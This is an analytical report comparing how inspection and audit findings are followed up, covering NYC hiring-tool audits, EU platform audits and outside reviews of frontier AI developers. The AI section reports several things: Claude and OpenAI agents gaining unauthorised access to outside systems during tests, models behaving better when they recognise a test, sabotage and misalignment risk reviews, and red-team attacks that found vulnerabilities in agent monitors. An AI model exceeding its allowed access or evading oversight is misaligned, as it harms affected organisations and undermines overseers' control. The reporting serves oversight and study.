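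Almost all the published audits gave impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer can also avoid publishing a bad result by no longer using the tool or by deciding that the law does not cover it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. They may also miss bias in the tools they cover. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), working for an auditing firm, collected audits made under the law. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the weaknesses they saw.

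### The state's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

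The main figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17, so the department caught at most about 6% of what the auditors saw. Auditors in Gujarat reported a larger share, even though the factories they audited paid them, which gave them a motive to overlook problems. The city had no such motive, so its reviewers more likely did not know what to look for. Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the law leaves employers much room to say that it does not apply to them.

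The department received two complaints in two years. The low number may partly reflect misrouted calls, since the city correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls that state auditors made. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which are the violations the law exists to prevent. With two complaints and one problem found, the city had almost nothing to penalise, whatever the size of the fines.

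The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Lawyers have since told employers to expect stricter enforcement, and in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the audit among developments employers should watch. Better routing of calls would be easy, but it would not help applicants who don't know that software rejected them. The city also has no list of the employers that use these tools.

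### How Europe audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms, including on illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services directly, and each must hire and pay an independent auditor every year.

To protect auditors' independence, EU law bars them from auditing a platform if they sold it other services in the previous 12 months, from charging fees that depend on the result, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). A stricter limit of three years in Gujarat did not prevent dishonest audits.

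Auditors give an opinion on each obligation:

- **Positive**: the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments**: it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements.
- **Negative**: it did not comply.

An auditor without enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. A negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. When an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor normally recommends what to change and by when. The platform must then publish a reply explaining how it will carry out each recommendation or why it will not.

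KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the auditors' opinions from the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors. The shares of obligations exclude those on which auditors gave no opinion.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
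| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |

Sources differ on the number of negative opinions in the first round. Zornetta's table lists 39 obligations as "not compliant" and 93 as "partly compliant". These 132 obligations are 11% of the 1,195 on which auditors reached a conclusion, and KPMG also reports that 11% of opinions were negative. KPMG therefore probably counts "partly compliant" as negative, which would put the total at about 130. Auditors reached no conclusion on another 110 obligations, 53 of them because the Commission was already investigating.

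Some negative opinions concern minor lapses. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers five services and 352 obligations, of which 21 received a negative opinion. Google Shopping received one because a single policy lacked a summary, and YouTube received one because 24 of its 33 sets of terms were not available in every official EU language. Google objects that one such lapse makes the opinion on a whole service negative, even if the company fixed it during the year. The complaint is fair, and American meat inspection records had the same problem. A regulator would have to sort these opinions by importance before acting on them.

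The fall from 11% to 6% suggests that platforms corrected many problems between rounds. Part of the fall may have other causes, since four platforms were new to the audit and X, formerly Twitter, had changed its auditor. Some results got worse. Of the platforms audited on the rule that they must promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision, 43% received negative opinions, up from 15%. KPMG saw limited evidence that fixes in this area would last. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform, though its auditor grades whole articles of the law at once, which may exaggerate the change.

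### What auditors leave out

Auditors often give no opinion on the rules that matter most. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating them, and EY reasoned that the Commission might hold contrary evidence it had not seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists these provisions, which include the rules on reporting illegal content, protecting children and assessing risks to society.

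Auditors have some reason to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation, since an auditor who clears a company shortly before the regulator condemns it looks foolish and could face legal claims. Holznagel replies that nothing in the law allows this, and that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. An auditor's task is to judge the evidence available, and the regulator's suspicion is a reason to look harder. Instead, opening an investigation now removes the independent check until the investigation ends.

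Platforms also supply many of the standards for their own audits. EY agreed with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. The DSA requires platforms to act "without undue delay" on users' complaints, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, followed by a 24-hour block. EY then checked Facebook against these definitions, so a failure that a lenient definition allows does not become a finding.

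The audits of risk management had a similar weakness. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, and rarely whether it had identified the right ones. Only one platform, X, received negative opinions on risk management.

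### How platforms answered their auditors

Google's reply shows the system working fairly well. By the time Google published it, the company had corrected 18 of its 21 negative findings. EY had checked 11 of those corrections during the audit, including nine for findings from the previous year, and Google reported the other seven itself. A yearly audit includes a follow-up inspection, which the FDA's worst-graded food plants often waited more than a year to get.

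Some of Google's answers were not commitments. For example, EY asked YouTube to publish 23 sets of terms in the two languages they lacked, and YouTube replied that it would assess them and make changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate". A count of accepted recommendations would probably include this recommendation.

After its first audit, Meta (2024) said that it had taken steps wherever the auditor recommended adjustments. The auditor had skipped the most contested rules, so Meta had less to address than it might have otherwise.

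X was less willing to accept its auditor's recommendations. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it nine negative opinions. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) answers each recommendation. Of the first six, which all concern rules that FTI graded "positive with comments", X accepted two, accepted two in part and refused two. One refusal concerned FTI's view that accounts with many followers or a paid checkmark could receive special treatment. X replied that context matters in moderation and that paying users are subject to the same rules as everyone else.

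X also refused FTI's recommendations on risk management. FTI had found that X did not properly examine how its recommendation algorithm and advertising affected risks to society. Unlike the other auditors, FTI had given its opinion while the Commission was still investigating. According to Albert, X refused because the investigation was unfinished, the law was unclear, and the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI.

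For the second round, X hired BDO, a firm that follows the industry's guidance on withholding such opinions. X (2025) lists ten provisions on which BDO gave no opinion, including those on risk management, and it contains no recommendations. BDO graded another 14 provisions positive with comments after checking only how X had designed its processes, because nothing had triggered the rules during the period. One of those rules requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. It is hard to believe that nobody on X did so in ten months, unless X sets a very high threshold for "frequently".

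FTI's findings on risk management were therefore neither corrected nor re-examined. The case resembles the Gujarat audits, but those were tested in a controlled experiment, and one change of auditor is much weaker evidence. X may have changed auditors for other reasons, such as price. AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, was the only other platform to change auditors, and it seems to have moved from KPMG to FTI, the firm that had been hard on X.

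### What the Commission has done

The Commission begins with requests for information. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings, and it can then issue preliminary findings, accept binding commitments from the company, or adopt a final decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. KPMG counted 58 requests and 15 investigations by January 2026. By early December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report. The Commission's list of designated platforms records its actions against each one. The main cases are these:

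| Company | Proceedings opened | Results by 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Commitment to withdraw a rewards scheme, August 2024; latest preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Meta | April 2024 | One case closed on commitments, November 2026; preliminary findings in others |
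| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026; new preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Four pornography sites | May 2025 | No fine |
| Shein | 2026 | No fine |

The three fines have little to do with the audits. The Commission fined X for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor advertisement archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. It had opened that case eight months before FTI finished the first audit. FTI concluded that X complied on researcher access, as Zornetta notes, although the Commission had already made a preliminary finding that X did not.

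AliExpress received the largest fine, €550 million. The Commission found that the company had overestimated how well its systems removed illegal goods. *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* (The Brussels Times) reports that the decision drew on the Commission's own testing. Many counterfeit or unsafe products stayed online for weeks after detection. KPMG, the company's auditor in the first round, had given no opinion on the risk rules because of the investigation. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored improvements the company had made.

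Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, had not published any audit by December 2025, more than a year after the Commission opened its case against the company. The Commission fined Temu for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products.

So an auditor had cleared X on one of the three points, AliExpress's auditor had declined to judge, and Temu had no published audit. The same pattern holds in cases without a fine. On 30 November 2026 the Commission closed a case against Meta after the company made several promises, including to make it easier to report illegal content, a subject EY had not covered in the first round of audits. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that three days later, in a case opened in April 2024, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta does too little against fraudulent advertisements. Stripchat, the only platform with an entirely positive audit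 in 2025, was one of the four pornography sites already under formal proceedings.

This is partly because the Commission opened most of its big cases before the first audit reports came out in November 2024, so those cases could not have started from audits. The Commission can also gather its own evidence through investigators, test purchases and demands for documents. Its decisions must survive a challenge in court, where an auditor's opinion based on a platform's own definitions would carry little weight.

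Auditors and the Commission also focused on different subjects. Auditors found the most fault with definite duties, such as sending notifications on time, publishing complete statistics and translating terms. Most of the Commission's requests concerned risk assessment, followed by recommendation algorithms, advertising and children, according to KPMG's analysis. Auditors were cautious on these broader questions. The Commission may reasonably leave missing translations for the platforms to fix and use its investigators on problems such as dangerous toys.

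The audits may still influence the Commission in ways that outsiders cannot see. It receives the full reports, while the public gets edited versions, and a negative opinion could prompt a request for information. The clearest public use of the audits is in the yearly EU report on risks from large platforms, which draws on them among other sources, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The Commission does not publish what it did about each negative opinion. No fine can be traced to any of the roughly 130 negative opinions from the first round, and outsiders can learn which problems the platforms corrected only from the platforms' own replies and the next year's audit.

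### Missing findings and unused findings

Comparing the share of findings that lead to penalties would make New York's system look better than it is. If the city had fined the one company where it found a problem, its rate would have been 100%, while Europe's is close to zero. Yet the European system has produced far more corrections, because auditors visit every platform that publishes a report, record what they find and return a year later. In New York, violations go unrecorded when an employer decides that the law does not apply, an applicant never learns about the software, or a reviewer overlooks a missing document, and stricter fines would not change that. In Europe, the most important findings are lost when auditors decline to judge, and the rest are hard to trace from the report to the regulator.

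Both laws let the audited company make judgments that affect what the audit can find. An employer judges whether its software "substantially assists" a decision, and a platform defines words like "frequently". Even an honest auditor cannot make up for a definition that leaves out the violation. New York could limit this discretion by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to register it, and the Commission could do so by issuing its own definitions. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and KPMG expects auditors to use them as a benchmark.

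The Commission now depends directly on an audit in one case. On 26 October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its violations. Temu has four months to carry out the plan, and an independent external auditor must check the work, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. The Commission will then decide whether the measures have reduced the risk to consumers. This audit, which verifies corrections after a penalty, resembles the engineers' return visits in Bangladesh, except that those engineers did not work for the factory. If Temu chooses and pays its auditor, as platforms do for the yearly audits, the Commission will need to test the results itself. It has reason to, because in November it preliminarily found that Temu often fails to follow up on the surprise product inspections it carries out itself.

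## Frontier AI developers: what has followed from findings so far, and what the new rules require

European law requires large online platforms to hire an auditor every year. No law yet requires the same of frontier developers, though one in Illinois will from 2028. Until then, outside findings about these companies come mostly from evaluators the companies have invited. Developers have fixed some of the problems these evaluators found, mostly ones they could fix within weeks, and have left others unresolved. The evaluators cannot impose fines, and some have needed the company's permission to publish.

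Much of the public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR seldom reports a broken rule because, until recently, there were few rules to break. It usually concludes that a company's evidence is too weak to support its claim, or recommends a change. These criticisms are the closest thing frontier developers have to inspection findings, and they are just as easy to ignore.

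### OpenAI's response to 17 recommendations

The best count of what has followed from findings comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. A malicious user could train such a model further to make it more dangerous. OpenAI tried this itself before the release, in biology and chemistry and in hacking, to see whether the model could reach the "High" capability level in the company's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it classed as urgent.

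| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones made | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. OpenAI counted nine in total, probably because it included an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI also listed which recommendations it adopted and rejected in an appendix to the model's documentation, which tells the public more than it can learn about repairs to American railroads.

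Some of the changes mattered, including one to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. METR had asked for more checks on this test. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten expert scores on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a misleading result there could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test turned out to overstate performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all its models.

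The urgent recommendation that stayed partly open asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI first answered that it decides by making a broad judgement of test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can see that OpenAI improved its tests, but they do not know what result would have put the model at the High level.

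The share of recommendations that OpenAI adopted would also have been lower under looser terms, because OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published version of OpenAI's paper. Those differences concerned OpenAI's follow-up on the High criteria, the one urgent point that OpenAI had not fully met.

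### Anthropic's risk reports in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's publications include four reviews of the 2026 reports. In all four, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low but found weaknesses in how Anthropic had assessed it.

In March, METR assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harm that a model might do by acting against its developer's wishes. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But it thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and because METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. Anthropic had sent METR a revised report within three weeks of the first version, and METR assessed the revision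 in a second document, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

In its May review of the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D), METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a small survey of how the company used its model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned changes, including an easy correction to the count. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes these changes into account and no longer faults the presentation of the evidence. But METR still objected that the argument left out an important possibility, that AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automated any of it.

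Both reviews came after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not affect that decision. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. By then it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, a reason that weakens with each new model. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's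 methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had much better access for its review of the section on automated R&D. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to do the research.

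The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic set for itself, and said that the public report understated the acceleration. This comes closer to a finding in the ordinary sense than anything else METR wrote about Anthropic in 2026, because it compares the company's conduct with its own commitment.

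### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. The finding based on the most access is therefore the hardest for outsiders to check.

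Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but argued that explaining the cause of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stood against its safety policy and introduce new safety measures.

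This is a good argument against publishing the material but a weaker one against showing it to officials in confidence. After a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make its work hard to verify. Any recipient might leak the material. METR itself disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

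On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones, so it did not concede that the July models had met the threshold. METR's review may have prompted the statement, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

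Anthropic can also rewrite the commitments METR judges it against. It replaced its safety policy early in 2026, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, calls the new version more a plan of action than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on updated thresholds for automated R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons, and on changes to its rules for redaction and review. An update can be an improvement, and METR had complained in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked partial automation. But a finding is hard to follow from one report to the next if the threshold has changed in between.

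As a further check, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's reviews went ahead anyway, but at the company's invitation.

### Lapses that the developers disclosed themselves

Developers themselves reported some of the most serious lapses on record. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that the automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and describes it as the most serious item in the report.

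Anthropic had apparently closed the gap about four months before it told the public, and it received no penalty. Airlines that disclose their errors to the FAA also avoid a fine, but they have to do so promptly, whereas Anthropic chose when to disclose this lapse and how much to say.

A second admission shows that preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in three cases during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed,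 which contained a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic notified the organisations affected. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company has since tightened its test environments, suspended many tests that need internet access and begun monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. These changes are aimed at the cause as well as the four cases, but Anthropic did the searching itself, with its own model as the reviewer.

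Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of the faulty set-up and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled this better. The interpretation matters because a faulty set-up needs only a repair to the test, whereas misaligned goals would call for changes to the model.

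OpenAI had a similar incident in July, when an agent it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to the newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026). Earlier that month it had paused some work on a model called Astra after its own tests showed large gains in coding and hacking. X-Risk Daily reported that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Delays like these may cost a company racing its rivals more than a fine would, but they were temporary. In November OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

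METR has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October, METR reported the same kind of result at OpenAI after a three-week test with someone from Redwood Research. That test came after OpenAI announced its overhaul, which may not have covered monitoring. METR's list of publications includes no second test of either system, so the public cannot tell whether the companies have fixed the vulnerabilities.

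### California and New York: fines but no audit

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on their models before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The attorney general enforces the law in each state. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

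California's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of their revenue. That is a small sum for such companies, even if several violations are penalized separately.

Neither law requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley points out. The attorney general therefore has to learn about a violation from the developer, an employee, or an outsider who has only public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer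 such a complaint, so it can end without a public decision on who was right.

The dispute depended on OpenAI's wording, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure by promising less. Calvin accused Anthropic of doing this by writing a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker than the company's main safety policy. The framework had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. That may be so, since a company that can be fined for missing an ambitious target has a reason not to set one, but the state can still enforce only the more modest promise.

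### Illinois: an audit with no deadline for repairs

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. According to Cooley, the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

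Each year the developer must hire an outside auditor who has the right expertise and no conflicts of interest of the kinds that the law lists. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, examines its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements where appropriate. The developer then has 30 days from receiving the report to do three things:

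- publish a high-level summary of the findings
- publish a redacted version of the report
- send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general

This would partly solve the problem with METR's redactions, because state officials could read what the public cannot. They could also compare the audit with the summaries of risks from internal model use that large developers must send the emergency agency, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

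Cooley's summary of the Illinois law mentions no deadline for correcting a deviation after an audit report, no duty to answer the auditor's recommendations and no amounts for fines. Platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act must at least publish a reply to each recommendation. A developer that leaves a breach in place is still breaking the Illinois law, and the next auditor should notice, but that audit comes a year later and the developer chooses the auditor. The words "substantially" and "material" also leave the auditor to decide which faults are large enough to report.

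The audits may still have consequences outside this process. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. If the attorney general has a report, the developer has a strong reason to fix the problems it describes, but also a reason to route sensitive assessments through its lawyers, where an auditor may not see them.

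The law may no longer be in force by the time of its first audit. According to Calvin, Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure it was better than no bill at all, given how much state law it would override.

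### The European Union: powers to order a correction

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies whose models pose systemic risk have additional duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Both sets of duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

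According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

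These powers cover the middle of the process much better than the state laws do. The Office can make its own findings without relying on an auditor chosen by the company, and it can order a correction. Anthropic could refuse a request from the House of Commons committee, but a company that refuses a formal request for information from the AI Office risks a fine for the refusal alone.

The Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange in which it assesses how a company complies and clarifies questions. These dialogues took place before August 2026, and the Office says they will continue and may intensify. The Office may use its formal powers if a dialogue does not resolve its concerns. The dialogues are a form of advisory action, and outsiders may never learn what the Office found or whether the company fixed it. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission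 took about two years to go from opening a case to imposing a fine.

The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market. METR drew much of its evidence on Anthropic from unreleased models, and the August report disclosed one, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. The AI Office may find it harder to enforce the Act on a model that is never released. The Illinois law, by contrast, explicitly covers the risks of internal use.

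### The White House Accord: auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord's voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

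Anthropic had already begun working with independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have expertise and independence, so they cannot hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

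Close access could solve one problem METR had in the spring, when its reviews came out weeks after the model, because evaluators inside the company can object before a release. But the company can still release the model over their objections. The Accord is voluntary, so a developer that rejects its auditor's findings breaks only a promise, unless it has written that promise into a framework that California or New York can enforce. No one has yet said publicly which official, if any, would receive an auditor's report or follow it up.

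### The stages compared

The table compares the five sets of rules. A dash means that Cooley, Wilson Sonsini, Anthropic and Reuters describe no provision for that stage.

| Stage | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |
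| Required independent audit | — | — | Yearly | — (the AI Office can evaluate models itself) | Yes, but voluntary |
| Who receives the findings | — | — | Emergency agency and attorney general; redacted version for the public | AI Office, from its own work | — |
| Duty to correct a finding | — | — | — | If the AI Office orders it | — |
| Deadline for correction | — | — | — | — | — |
| Who may penalise | Attorney general | Attorney general | — | European Commission | — |
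| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | No amount given | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | — |
| Scheduled re-check | — | — | Next yearly audit | — | — |

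## Why findings drop out: what the cases share and where they differ

The new rules for frontier developers have gaps after the audit, and the older inspection systems have similar gaps at other points. In most cases, the largest share of findings drops out when an official or a company decides whether to act on them. The table compares the figures from each case.

| Case | Unit counted | Share penalised | Share re-inspected or verified | Stage of greatest loss |
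|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 2025 | Defects | 2.5% recommended for a fine | Not published | Inspector's decision to recommend a fine |
| US food plants (FDA) | Inspections with the worst grade | About 5% (2011–2015) | 9% within six months, about 92% eventually (2017–2023) | Choice of a letter over a binding action |
| US meat plants, late 2024 | Noncompliance records | 0.34% | No count, but inspectors are on site | Between the record and an administrative action |
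| US nursing homes, 2013–2017 | Findings | 27% imposed, 2% carried out | 53% with adequate evidence of correction (seven states, 2012–2016) | Withdrawal before the sanction takes effect |
| US aviation, 1990–1996 | Inspections that found problems | 29% led to an enforcement case | Not recorded | Inspector's decision to open a case |
| US mines, 2013–2019 | Violations | About 98% | 69% by the deadline, about 97% within two weeks of it | Checks that the hazard has gone |
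| Gujarat, 2008 | Factories over a pollution limit | About one closure order for every four or five | No count | Factories moderately over the limit |
| Bangladesh, 2017 | Problems (repairs) and factories (penalties) | About 5% of factories cut off | About 80% of problems reported or verified as corrected | The last repairs at each factory |
| New York hiring tools, 2023–2025 | 32 companies reviewed | No fine reported | No count | Before anyone records a finding |
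| EU platforms, 2024 audits | About 130 negative opinions | None traced to a fine | Audited again each year | Between the audit report and the regulator |
| Frontier AI, 2025 | METR's 17 recommendations to OpenAI | None, as METR cannot fine | 8 implemented, by METR's count | Company's decision to adopt |

Only the rows for railroads, nursing homes and mines are roughly comparable, because all three count individual findings of every grade. The FDA row leaves out all inspections with a lesser grade, and the meat row includes records of trivial faults. In Bangladesh, the 5% is a share of factories and the 80% is a share of problems, so the two figures are not comparable. The AI row comes from a single review, and most of its recommendations did not concern a broken rule.

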